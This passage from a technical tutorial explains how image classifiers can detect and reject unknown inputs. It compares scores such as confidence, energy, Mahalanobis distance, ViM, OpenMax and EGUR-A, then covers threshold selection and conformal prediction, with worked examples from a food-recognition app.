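Li and colleagues accept an "anything else" class if its examples share some structure and represent what the system will encounter in use. Road obstacles nearly meet both requirements, since they are all objects on a road, seen from a car. Unlisted skin conditions are harder to represent, as the winners of the skin-image competition found.

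The food app's makers could start with the images that users already upload. These show which unknowns are common, and they come from the same phones as the food pictures. If many show apple tarts or other near unknowns, the ImageNet results support using a background class over outlier exposure or Objectosphere.

Developers can estimate how well a classifier will reject unknown classes it wasn't trained on by withholding some of them from training. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on about half of the available unknown classes and testing on the rest to choose λ and ξ. The same test would show whether an app trained to reject pets and receipts also rejects selfies. The developers should also test the app on known dishes in poor light and unusual styles, because the ordinary test set would not reveal the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues found.

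Even a thorough test covers only the kinds of unknown that somebody thought to collect. A background class therefore works best alongside a detection score that needs no examples of unknowns. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that this combination gave the best result on all three ImageNet splits in their experiments.

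## Can unknown inputs be detected without examples of them?

Suppose the makers of the food app have no photographs of unknown things, or want protection against kinds they did not think to collect. They can still compute a detection score from numbers the trained network already produces, and set the threshold using only photographs of pizza, quiche and salad. Most such methods leave the network unchanged, so developers can add them to a finished classifier. Each works only if unknown inputs differ from known ones in a particular way, such as producing lower logits or unusual features.

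### Scores from the outputs

The simplest score is the confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It relies on a network spreading its probabilities more evenly over the classes when the input is unknown. In their tests, a digit classifier's confidence averaged 91 percent on random noise but was usually even higher on real digits, so the AUROC was 0.90. The score did worse when the unknown inputs were closer to the training data. The AUROC was 0.75 for a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics and tested with posts on five others. Even so, Salehi and colleagues described the baseline in 2021 as still hard to beat.

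Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that when many classes are similar, a network may have low confidence in a familiar object because it divides its probability among several labels. Suppose the food app has 12 labels, ten of them for kinds of quiche, and a photograph of a quiche produces logits of 8 for all ten and 0 for pizza and salad. Its confidence is only 0.10. A selfie with a logit of 3 for pizza and 0 for everything else has a confidence of 0.65, so any confidence threshold that rejects the selfie would also reject the quiche. The researchers instead use the largest logit as the score, which is 8 for the quiche and 3 for the selfie.

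The benefit depends on the label set. On CIFAR-10, which has ten quite different classes, the average AUROC was 0.901 with confidence and 0.902 with the maximum logit. For a classifier of 365 types of scene, switching from confidence to the maximum logit raised the average from 0.76 to 0.86. Most of that gain came from artificial blobs and textures. For photographs of scenes outside the 365 types, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

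The energy score uses all the logits at once. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, take the logarithm of the sum in the denominator of softmax, known as the log-sum-exp:

score = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The negative of this number is called the energy, a term from physics, so a known input should have low energy. The table shows the three scores for the pizza and the selfie that softmax could not distinguish.

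| Score | Pizza (logits 6, 2, 1) | Selfie (logits −4, −8, −9) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Maximum logit | 6 | −4 |
| Log-sum-exp | 6.02 | −3.98 |

The logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp. For the pizza this is 6 − 6.02, and for the selfie it is −4 + 3.98, so both come to about −0.02. Liu and colleagues observe that both terms tend to be higher for known inputs, so subtracting one from the other discards useful information. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.00 on a known photograph and 0.99 on a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

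Cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it is not obvious why their overall level should be higher for known inputs. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises it indirectly. For example, a pizza might have logits of 4 for "pizza" and 2 and 1 for the other classes. A training step of size one, applied directly to the logits, would raise the first by 0.16 and lower the others by 0.11 and 0.04. The average logit would stay the same, but the log-sum-exp would rise from 4.17 to 4.29 because the largest logit counts most. This happens whenever the correct class already has the highest probability. Training never lowers the log-sum-exp for selfies, so the score works only if the increase for known inputs doesn't carry over to them.

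The fixed "none of the above" term that Matan and colleagues added to softmax relies on the same difference. Its probability exceeds one half exactly when the log-sum-exp is below the constant α.

In tests of a CIFAR-10 classifier on six sets of unknown images, the energy score lowered average FPR95 from 51 to 33 percent. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number sets. The improvement was therefore mostly at thresholds that accept nearly all known inputs.

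None of these scores would identify the watermelon as an unknown input. Its maximum logit and energy score are both about 23, compared with about 6 for an ordinary apple.

### Distances between features

Each logit is a weighted sum of the network's features, so some information can be lost in the last step. If a combination of features has no effect on any logit, an unknown input can differ from every known one in that combination and still get the same logits as a known input. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which researchers distorted images heavily while changing the features only in combinations that don't affect the logits. The images no longer resembled any known class, but the network's confidence stayed high.

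Scores computed from features can use this information. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, the same measure that later failed to separate dogs from cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Developers calculate the average features of each known class, μ, and a single matrix, Σ, that describes how features vary around these averages. For an input with features f, the score is the largest value over all classes of

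−(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This score is the squared distance with a minus sign, so a higher score means the input is more like the known classes. Suppose pizzas average 10 on one feature and 4 on another, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the two features vary independently. If pizza is the nearest class, an image with features of 14 and 4 is two standard deviations away and scores −4. An image with features of 10 and 6 is closer in ordinary distance but four standard deviations away, so it scores −16.

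The score assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, distribution, and that all classes have the same spread. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that if features are distributed this way, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of the same form as softmax. But other distributions can lead to the same form, so a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian.

They improved the score by combining distances from several layers of the network and by slightly adjusting each image before scoring it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers, the FPR95 was 68 percent with confidence, 45 percent with the plain distance and 4 percent with both changes. However, they chose how much weight to give each layer by training a second classifier on validation examples. Wang and colleagues also tried combining several layers, on a larger network trained on ImageNet,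 and the average AUROC was 0.56, much worse than with confidence.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested a trained network's features statistically and found that no class had Gaussian features. Their method compares each input with individual training examples instead of class averages. It scales every list of features to a length of one, finds the k-th nearest training example, and uses the negative of the distance to that example as the score. They set k to 50 for CIFAR-10, so one odd training photograph cannot make everything near it count as known.

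The nearest-neighbor score relies only on unknown inputs lying farther from the training data than known ones do, so the classes can have any shape. Developers have to store the features of the training images, but modern search programs can find the nearest neighbors among them in milliseconds.

For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier tested on five sets of unknown images, the average FPR95 was 29 percent with nearest neighbors and 38 percent with both the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score. The methods' ranking depended heavily on the set of unknown images. The Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 9 percent on house numbers, compared with 28 percent for nearest neighbors, but 84 percent on photographs of scenes, compared with 48 percent for nearest neighbors.

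Training affected the results even more than the choice between these scores. When Sun and colleagues trained another network with a loss that draws images of the same class together, the average FPR95 for nearest neighbors fell to 11 percent.

### Features outside the usual directions

The features of known images vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions with the most variation form what Wang and colleagues call the principal space. They score an input by how far its features lie outside that space, a distance called the residual. *In or Out?* (2023), a paper on evaluating detectors for ImageNet, explains the underlying assumption that meaningful features lie in the principal space, while the features of unknown inputs also extend beyond it.

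Suppose a network has three features, and known dishes vary widely on the first two but stay close to zero on the third. The principal space is then the plane of the first two features. An image with features of 6, 3 and 4 has a residual of 4, even if many pizzas share its first two values. For their main ImageNet test, Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 directions, which they estimated from 200,000 training images.

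The residual does not depend on which class the input resembles. Their method, ViM (short for "virtual-logit matching"), therefore turns it into an extra logit and combines it with the ordinary ones:

unknown logit = c × residual

The constant c is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual. If these averages are 6 and 2, c is 3. Suppose two images both have logits of 6, 2 and 1, but their residuals are 1.5 and 4. Multiplying the residuals by c gives unknown logits of 4.5 and 12. Softmax over all four logits then gives the unknown output a probability of 0.18 for the first image and 0.997 for the second.

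Developers use these probabilities only as scores, since they don't estimate how likely an input is to be unknown. For example, a pizza with the same logits and an average residual of 2 would get an unknown logit of 6 and a probability of 0.49. Developers still have to choose a threshold. The score ranks inputs in the same order as the energy score minus c times the residual.

Wang and colleagues compared the scores on a network trained on ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC for photographs of textures, the AUROC for images of plant and animal species, and the average AUROC over these and two other sets.

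| Score | Textures | Species | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.773 |
| Maximum logit | 0.817 | 0.868 | 0.793 |
| Energy | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| Residual | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

The textures had the largest residuals of the four sets and the species had the smallest, which explains much of the pattern. An unlisted species may produce the same kinds of features as the listed ones in a slightly different combination. ViM did better on species than the residual alone because it also uses the logits, but it was only slightly better than plain confidence.

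All these scores also depend on the network. With a different network, trained first on a much larger collection of images, confidence alone had an average AUROC of 0.894, nearly as high as ViM's on the original network. ViM's average with the different network was 0.962.

### Open space risk

The fruit sorter labels everything wider than 5 cm an apple, so it would call a watermelon an apple, even though none of its training apples was nearly that large. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from the training examples open space, and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known label there. Many classifiers assign one anyway, no matter how far the input is from the examples. If a flat boundary separates two classes, for instance, each class gets everything on its side.

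They propose measuring the danger for each class by a ratio:

open space risk = size of the open space with the class's label / size of all the space with that label

To keep these sizes finite, they count only the space inside a large ball that contains the training examples.

Suppose the training apples range from 6 to 9 cm without large gaps, and any diameter within 1 cm of a training apple counts as close. Fruit between 5 and 10 cm is close, and the rest is open space. If the largest diameter under consideration is 105 cm, the label "apple" covers the 100 cm from 5 to 105 cm, of which 95 cm is open space, so the risk is 95 percent. If a sorter stopped using the label at 12 cm, the label would cover 7 cm, of which 2 cm is open space, and the risk would be 29 percent.

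Bendale and Boult (2014) proved in *Towards Open World Recognition* that a threshold can reduce this risk to any desired level if the score keeps falling as an input moves away from the training examples. Confidence, the maximum logit and the energy score do not meet this condition, because all three can rise with distance, as they do for the watermelon. Bendale and Boult also warn that a threshold strict enough to remove all the risk may leave the classifier with little or no ability to recognize new examples of its known classes.

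The Mahalanobis distance meets the condition as long as the features vary at least slightly in every direction. The nearest-neighbor score does not, because Sun and colleagues scale all feature vectors to the same length. An input whose features are each a thousand times larger than a pizza's would get the same score as the pizza. The residual doesn't meet it either, since an input can move any distance within the principal space without changing its residual.

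Low open space risk does not protect against unknown inputs that lie near the training data. An orange 7 cm wide falls among the training apples, where the risk is zero by definition. Whether an input counts as near also depends on the space in which developers measure distance. The dogs whose features matched those of cats were far from the training data as images but close to it as features.

### OpenMax

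Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to limit open space risk in an already trained network. It replaces softmax with a calculation that includes an "unknown" output, and it treats the whole list of logits as a pattern. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales. A fooling image may produce a high logit for "hammerhead" without the others, so its pattern is far from the usual one for hammerheads.

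To prepare the method, developers take the training images that the network labels correctly and average the logits for each class. They then measure how far each image's logits lie from its class average. For each class, they fit a Weibull distribution, a curve used to describe extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. For any new distance, the curve gives a probability, w, that the input is too far out to belong to the class.

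When a new input arrives, OpenMax reduces its ten largest logits:

new logit = old logit × (1 − r × w)

The factor r depends on the rank of the class. It is 0.9 for the class with the largest logit, 0.8 for the next, and so on down to zero. OpenMax adds up the amounts it has removed, and the total becomes the logit for "unknown". It then applies softmax to all the logits, including the new one. The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper has the effect of distance reversed, so that inputs close to the average would lose the most, but the text describes rejecting inputs that are far away.)

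With only three classes, the same rule sets r to two thirds, one third and zero. Suppose a selfie produces logits of 6, 2 and 1, a pattern very different from those of most pizzas and quiches, so w is 0.95 for pizza and 0.90 for quiche.

| Output | Old logit | Amount removed | New logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| Quiche | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| Salad | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
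| Unknown | none | none | 4.4 | 0.84 |

OpenMax therefore rejects the selfie. But it uses only the logits, so if pizzas usually produced logits of 6, 2 and 1, w would be low and OpenMax would accept the selfie.

The calculation also works only when the large logits are positive. If the selfie's logits were −4, −8 and −9 and the values of w stayed the same, multiplying the logits by numbers below one would raise them, and "unknown" would get a negative logit. "Pizza" would then win with a probability of 0.95. Adding the same constant to every logit beforehand would prevent this without changing the distances.

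A very large logit no longer guarantees that an input is accepted. If the watermelon is certain to be an outlier (w = 1) and r is 0.9, its "apple" logit falls from 23 to 2.3 and "unknown" gets at least 20.7. Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on the "unknown" probability limits open space risk if distance is measured between logits rather than images.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network that labels about 57 percent of the known test photographs correctly. The test had 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes that only an earlier version of ImageNet included, and 15,000 of the fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network, or 12.3 percent of the total. Rejecting images when the plain network's confidence fell below the best threshold achieved about two thirds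 of that gain, which left OpenMax ahead by 3,450 images, or 4.3 percent.

Some of the advantage came from fooling images, which OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting but which users of a real app would seldom upload. OpenMax also doesn't avoid unknown examples entirely, because Bendale and Boult suggest using a sample of unknown images, along with training images, to choose the final threshold, the number of distances for the Weibull curve and the number of logits to reduce. Fitting the curve to more distances led OpenMax to reject more unknown images but also more known ones.

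OpenMax usually fails to reject an unknown class that is only a slight variant of a known one. For example, an unlisted shark produces high logits for the listed sharks and for whales, much as the listed hammerhead does.

### Confident mistakes on near unknowns

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) measures how often a classifier accepts near unknowns with high confidence. The study used 200 bird species, 100 known and 100 unknown. Its classifier took its features from DINOv2, a large image network, and added one layer trained to recognize the known species.

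With a threshold on confidence, the classifier accepted 16.3 percent of all the unknown birds. Of the unknown birds with a confidence of at least 0.9, it accepted 44.2 percent. The researchers propose this second figure as a measure, the high-confidence false acceptance rate:

rate = accepted unknown inputs with confidence ≥ 0.9 / all unknown inputs with confidence ≥ 0.9

They consider these errors especially harmful because many systems send only low-confidence cases to a person.

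When the detection score is the confidence itself, the rate is bound to be high. The threshold in the bird test must have been above 0.9, or the classifier would have accepted all the high-confidence birds. Every unknown bird it accepted was therefore in the high-confidence group, so the accepted birds make up a larger percentage of that group than of all the unknown birds. The two figures also imply that about 37 percent of the unknown birds had a confidence of at least 0.9. The measure is more informative for comparing scores that are not based on confidence.

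Better features did not solve the problem. When DINOv2 replaced an older network, ResNet-50, on a collection of aircraft models, the share of known aircraft that the classifier accepted and labeled correctly rose from 10 to 50 percent, but the high-confidence false acceptance rate also rose, from 48 to 87 percent. This comparison does not hold the share of rejected known inputs constant, so part of the increase in false acceptances may come from the better classifier accepting more inputs overall.

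### Evidence for the predicted class

Their remedy, EGUR-A, checks whether there is enough evidence that the input belongs to the predicted class. Suppose the food app labels an apple tart "quiche". EGUR-A compares the tart's features with those of the training photographs in four ways and converts each result into a strength between 0 and 1. The measurements in the table are invented.

| Check | Result for the tart | Limit | Strength |
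|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training quiches | 1.8 | At most 4.5 | 0.6 |
| That distance divided by the distance to the closest other class | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9 | At most 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of its nearest neighbors that are quiches | 70% | At least 50% | 0.4 |
| How much closer the average quiche is than the next class average | 25% | At least 5% | 0.2 |

Each quiche-like feature improves the tart's result on the first check, but the second shows that the tart is almost as close to another class. EGUR-A uses only the weakest of the four results, 0.1, so the local risk is 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. Averaging the four would give a risk of 0.675, because the better results would partly offset the weakest.

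An unknown input can still pass all four checks, so EGUR-A adds a residual like the one in ViM, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

total risk = b × local risk + (1 − b) × residual risk

If the tart's residual risk is 0.3 and b is 0.8, its total risk is 0.78. The system rejects any input whose total risk is above a threshold.

Chen and colleagues choose b using only known images. If the residual risk varies less relative to its average than the local risk does, they set b to 0.2. Otherwise, they find the value of b that gives the best accuracy on known images and subtract 0.2. The resulting values were 0.8 for birds, 0.6 for aircraft and 0.2 for a difficult set of ImageNet classes.

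EGUR-A's last step compares a single score with a threshold, although the method is presented as an alternative to doing so. The difference is that most of the information behind the score concerns the class the network predicted.

The table compares high-confidence false acceptance rates when every method rejects the same share of known inputs.

| Collection | Known inputs rejected | Confidence | Energy | ViM | EGUR-A |
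|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 33.3% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 46.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Difficult ImageNet classes | 23.8% | 84.7% | 44.1% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A had the lowest rate in all three comparisons, but much of the improvement on birds came from rejecting more inputs, both known and unknown. The original confidence threshold rejected 24 percent of the known birds and had a rate of 44.2 percent. Raising the threshold until it rejected 41 percent of them lowered the rate to 26.1 percent, and switching to EGUR-A lowered the rate by another 6.3 points.

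The advantage also disappears when the measure covers all unknown inputs. Confidence accepted 9.7 percent of the unknown birds, and EGUR-A accepted 11.6 percent. On aircraft and ImageNet, ViM's acceptance rate for unknown inputs was about one percentage point lower than EGUR-A's. On these results, a developer who worries about every false acceptance, not just the confident ones, would have little reason to prefer EGUR-A.

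Combining the two kinds of evidence added little in these tests. On birds, the four checks alone had a rate of 19.6 percent, slightly better than the full method, while the residual alone had 33.8 percent. On aircraft, the residual alone was slightly better than the full method, at 7.0 percent, while the checks alone had 24.1 percent. The residual alone was also slightly better on ImageNet, at 32.3 percent. Developers without unknown examples can't find out which kind of evidence suits their data, so a rule that favors the right one is useful.

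The rule for choosing b depends partly on unknown examples. Chen and colleagues subtract 0.2 because choosing b by known accuracy alone tended to let in more high-confidence unknowns. On aircraft, skipping the subtraction would have raised the rate from 7.1 to 11.0 percent. They then tried the rule on a collection of cars not used to design it, and it picked the best of the five values they considered.

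Both methods reject many known inputs. EGUR-A accepted and correctly labeled 58 percent of the known birds and only 27 percent of the known aircraft. The researchers call ViM's default setting impractical on aircraft because it rejects 84 percent of the known images, but rejecting 70 percent would also be too much for most uses. They note that developers can loosen the threshold to accept more known inputs, though this also increases false acceptances.

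EGUR-A also depends on the network's features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate an unknown class from a known one if their features overlap completely, as those of the dogs and cats nearly did. They suggest training the network on examples that closely resemble the known classes, which would again require examples of unknown inputs.

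## Where should the threshold for rejection be set?

A detection score ranks inputs from least to most likely to be known, but the developers of the food app still need a threshold to decide which ones to reject. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how many unknown inputs the app receives.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's work on rejecting printed characters gave the standard answer for the case where every input belongs to a listed class. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If the most probable label has probability p, then

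expected cost of answering = 1 − p

expected cost of rejecting = c

Rejecting has the lower expected loss when 1 − p is greater than c, so the classifier should reject when p is below 1 − c. If asking the user to type in the dish is a fifth as bad as a wrong entry in the food diary, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. The app should then answer "pizza" at a probability of 0.84, because the expected loss is 0.16 from answering and 0.2 from asking.

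Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true probability that the label is right, but the classifier's confidence is the probability that the label is right given that the input belongs to a listed class. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the classifier was 99.9 percent confident that a selfie was a pizza, but the probability fell to 4.7 percent once the calculation included selfies as a possibility. Chow's rule accepts the pizza label because the chance of error appears to be 0.1 percent, when it is actually 95.3 percent.

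Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that a threshold on confidence can fail completely when a class is missing. Suppose a classifier's only labels are pizza, quiche and salad, and it gives all three the same probability for an image. Its confidence is one third whether the chance that the image shows something else is 1 percent or 99 percent, so no threshold on confidence can accept an image in the first case and reject one in the second. A threshold on the largest logit can fail too, because the logit also does not reflect how common such images are among unknown inputs.

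They also derive the best possible rule. Suppose a false acceptance costs 1, like any other wrong label, rejecting a known input costs c, and rejecting an unknown input costs nothing. Their rule is then to reject when

(1 − confidence) + π / (1 − π) × R > c

Here π is the share of unknown inputs, and R is the image's probability among unknown inputs divided by its probability among known ones. If π is zero, the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) likewise treats the ordinary reject option as the special case where π is zero.

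Suppose c is 0.2, the confidence is 0.99 and R is 3. If 5 percent of inputs are unknown, the left side is 0.01 + 0.158, or 0.168, which is below c, so the app should answer. If 10 percent are unknown, the left side rises to 0.343, and the app should reject the same image.

Developers can't calculate R without knowing what the unknown inputs look like. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore either replace R with an existing detection score or estimate it from an unlabeled mixture of known and unknown inputs. *SCOD* (2024) concludes that the best rule sets a threshold on a weighted sum of two scores, one for likely mislabeling and one for unknown inputs. A threshold on either score alone is generally not enough.

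### How common unknown inputs are

Suppose the app receives 10,000 uploads, of which 5 percent are unknown. Its threshold accepts 95 percent of the known inputs, and its FPR95 is 60 percent. The app accepts 300 of the 500 unknown inputs and rejects the other 200. It also rejects 475 of the 9,500 known inputs, so only 200 of its 675 rejections are correct. The table repeats the calculation for two other shares of unknown inputs, with the same detector and threshold.

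| Share of unknown inputs | Known inputs rejected | Unknown inputs rejected | Rejections that are right | Accepted inputs that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 40 | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 475 | 200 | 29.6% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 250 | 2,000 | 88.9% | 38.7% |

Whether this threshold is better than accepting everything also depends on the share. If rejecting a known dish costs 0.2, the 475 mistaken rejections in the middle row cost 95, and the threshold prevents 200 false acceptances that would have cost 1 each. At a share of 1 percent, the mistaken rejections cost 99 and the threshold prevents only 40 false acceptances. (This slightly understates the benefit, because the app would have mislabeled some of the rejected dishes.)

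Developers who don't know the share can use an estimate. For a fixed threshold, the average loss changes linearly with the share, so only the expected share matters for minimizing expected loss. If 1 percent and 9 percent seem equally likely, the best threshold is the one for 5 percent. If a single bad month would be unacceptable for the app, the developers should also check the loss at 9 percent.

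### The Open-Set Classification Rate curve

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates known inputs from unknown ones, but neither counts a quiche that the app accepts and labels "pizza" as an error. Dhamija and colleagues, who designed the Objectosphere loss, proposed a curve that does. They call it the Open-Set Classification Rate curve, and adapted it from one used in face recognition. For every threshold it plots two rates against each other:

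correct classification rate = known inputs accepted with the correct label / all known inputs

false acceptance rate = unknown inputs accepted / all unknown inputs

The earlier example had 20 known dishes and 5 unknown inputs. Ten dishes scored 0.9, nine scored 0.6 and one scored 0.3, while the unknown inputs scored 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose the app correctly labels nine of the dishes at 0.9 and seven of those at 0.6, and mislabels the other four, including the one at 0.3.

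| Threshold | Correct classification rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9/20 = 45% | 0/5 = 0% |
| 0.6 | 16/20 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 0.2 | 16/20 = 80% | 5/5 = 100% |

At the lowest threshold the app rejects nothing, so the correct classification rate equals its ordinary accuracy. Lowering the threshold below 0.6 gains nothing in this example and lets in three more unknown inputs.

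Each rate is calculated from only known or only unknown inputs, so the curve doesn't depend on how many of each are in the test set. Rescaling the scores doesn't change it either. When Dhamija and colleagues squared one method's probabilities, the method looked better on a plot of accuracy against confidence, although every decision it could make was the same. Their own curve was identical for the two versions.

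"Reducing Network Agnostophobia" advises reading the curve at the false acceptance rate that an application can tolerate, because which method is best can depend on that rate. In the paper's test of CIFAR-10 classifiers on house numbers, Objectosphere beat a background class at a false acceptance rate of 1 percent, but at 10 percent the background class was slightly ahead, with a correct classification rate of 0.698 against 0.689. The background class was also ahead at 0.01 percent, but that rate corresponds to only two or three of the 26,032 house numbers, too few to show much about which method is better.

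The curve shows the available tradeoffs, but choosing among them also requires knowing the share of unknown inputs. In the food example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the rate of correct classification for known inputs by 35 percentage points and the rate of false acceptance for unknown inputs by 40. If 5 percent of 10,000 uploads are unknown, the app produces 3,325 more correct labels and 200 more false acceptances. If 50 percent are unknown, it produces 1,750 more correct labels and 2,000 more false acceptances.

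### Ranking decisions by their risk

Developers can also leave the threshold where it is and send the riskiest decisions to a person. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, calculate each decision's risk from the probability of each known class and of "unknown". Suppose the app accepts a photograph as pizza, with probabilities of 0.70 for pizza, 0.15 for the other two dishes together and 0.15 for unknown. The risk of a false acceptance is 0.15, and so is the risk of naming the wrong dish. If the app rejects a photograph with a 0.9 probability of being unknown, the risk of a false rejection is 0.1.

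Their method, MPRisk, multiplies each risk by a weight and adds the results. It also adds a penalty for rejected inputs of poor quality, since a blurred photograph of a known face can look unlike everyone in the gallery. The researchers choose the weights using a separate set of labeled examples.

The weights strongly affected MPRisk's score. On a large collection of faces, with a threshold that accepted 10 percent of the unknown people, MPRisk scored 0.83, compared with 0.44 when the weights were equal. On this scale, 0 means a random order and 1 means all the errors come first. An earlier method that learned from the same labeled examples scored 0.81.

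Weights chosen for one mix of errors can work badly on another. In a test on questions from Yahoo Answers, nearly all the errors were false rejections, so the chosen weights favored finding those. With these weights, the AUROC for finding false acceptances was 0.20, compared with 0.77 for equal weights and 0.5 for guessing. If unknown questions later became more common, a reviewer who checked decisions in the order these weights gave would tend to reach the false acceptances last.

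MPRisk doesn't solve the problem of an unknown share. The "mixed prior" in the title means that the known classes are treated as separate items and the unknown ones as a continuous range. Erlygin and colleagues set the prior probability of an unknown input to 0.5 in every test. They cite earlier work in which other values made little difference, but they did not test what happens when the costs or the gallery change after the weights have been chosen.

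### Choosing a threshold on trial data

Most developers try out thresholds on a validation set, which contains examples kept out of training. If they have no unknown examples, they can hold back some known classes and treat them as unknown. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026), for example, treats people as unknown if their vein patterns are in the dataset but not in the gallery, and can set the threshold to keep false acceptances below a fixed limit.

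A threshold chosen this way may not suit other conditions. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) warns that the ideal threshold for face recognition depends on the matching software, the operating conditions and the people involved, so operators have to work it out again for each deployment. *PACO* (2026), a paper on discovering new categories as images arrive, says that different tasks can need very different thresholds, which often makes manual tuning impractical.

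The plankton study by Chen and colleagues shows how much the choice of goal matters. They compared several ways to set a confidence threshold by measuring the distortion each produced, which is how far the groups' estimated shares are from their true shares. One method tries every threshold on artificial validation communities and keeps the one with the lowest average distortion. The table shows the distortion in separate test communities.

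| How the threshold was chosen | Baltic zooplankton | Baltic phytoplankton | Swiss lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known images | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Reject 95% of unknown images | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.522 |
| Lowest distortion in validation communities | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.120 |

A threshold that rejected 95 percent of the unknown images gave by far the worst counts, because the classifier also rejected many known organisms. A standard compromise between catching unknowns and avoiding false alarms also did badly. On the zooplankton, it accepted only 43 percent of the known images and gave a distortion of 0.498, whereas the threshold chosen for low distortion accepted 92 percent of the known images.

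The new method had a modest advantage over accepting 95 percent of known images. In most types of community, the advantage appeared once about 20 percent of the images were unknown and was clearest at 40 percent. For example, in communities dominated by one species, the new method lowered distortion from 0.151 to 0.119 when 40 percent of the images were unknown.

The validation communities also have to resemble the real ones. When the researchers copied the natural mix of images in each part of the zooplankton collection, 10 percent of the validation images were unknown, compared with 71 percent of the test images, and the chosen threshold did not transfer well. It also did worse than simpler methods when bubbles and fibers made up 20 percent or more of a sample, because the validation communities with unknowns had contained no bubbles or fibers. Even with a perfect match, no single threshold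 suits every purpose. One chosen to give the best estimate of species diversity raised the distortion to 0.212.

### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction gives up on naming one label and returns a set of plausible ones, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the correct label. Suppose the developers set aside 99 labeled photographs that the network has not trained on, and want the set to miss the correct label at most 10 percent of the time. For a new photograph, they consider each label in turn and calculate

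p-value = (1 + number of the 99 photographs that fit their own label no better) / 100

They keep every label with a p-value above 0.10. If they measure fit by softmax probability, they keep each label whose probability is at least the tenth-lowest that the network gave to the correct labels of the set-aside photographs. If that value is 0.60, a clear photograph of a pizza, with a probability of 0.84 for pizza, gets the set {pizza}. A photograph of a dish in a dark restaurant, with 0.50 for pizza and 0.45 for quiche, gets an empty set.

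The dark dish gets an empty set even though it is a known input, so an empty set does not reliably mean "none of these". In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) explain that empty sets can come from inputs that fit no class, from classes that are easy to tell apart, or from a high error allowance. If the developers allow an error rate of only 5 percent, the cutoff might fall to 0.40, and the dark dish would get {pizza, quiche}. Sadinle and colleagues suggest filling empty sets with the most probable label, or lowering the cutoffs until no set is empty. Both make sense when the list is complete, but they would also remove any sign of an unknown input.

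The opposite error is just as easy to produce. A selfie with a softmax probability of 0.976 for pizza gets the set {pizza}. When softmax is the measure of fit, the set is empty only if the confidence is below the cutoff, so conformal prediction detects unknown inputs exactly as well as a threshold on confidence does. Developers can measure fit by the distance between features instead, which may give the selfie an empty set, but the guarantee doesn't cover this.

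The guarantee requires the new photograph and the 99 set aside to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all 100 are random draws from the same stream of known dishes. The set then contains the correct label with probability at least 90 percent, so at most 10 percent of known inputs can get an empty set. This probability is an average over all photographs and all choices of the 99, so it may be lower for dark photographs or for a rare dish. Sadinle and colleagues show that developers can get a separate guarantee for each known class by giving each class its own cutoff.

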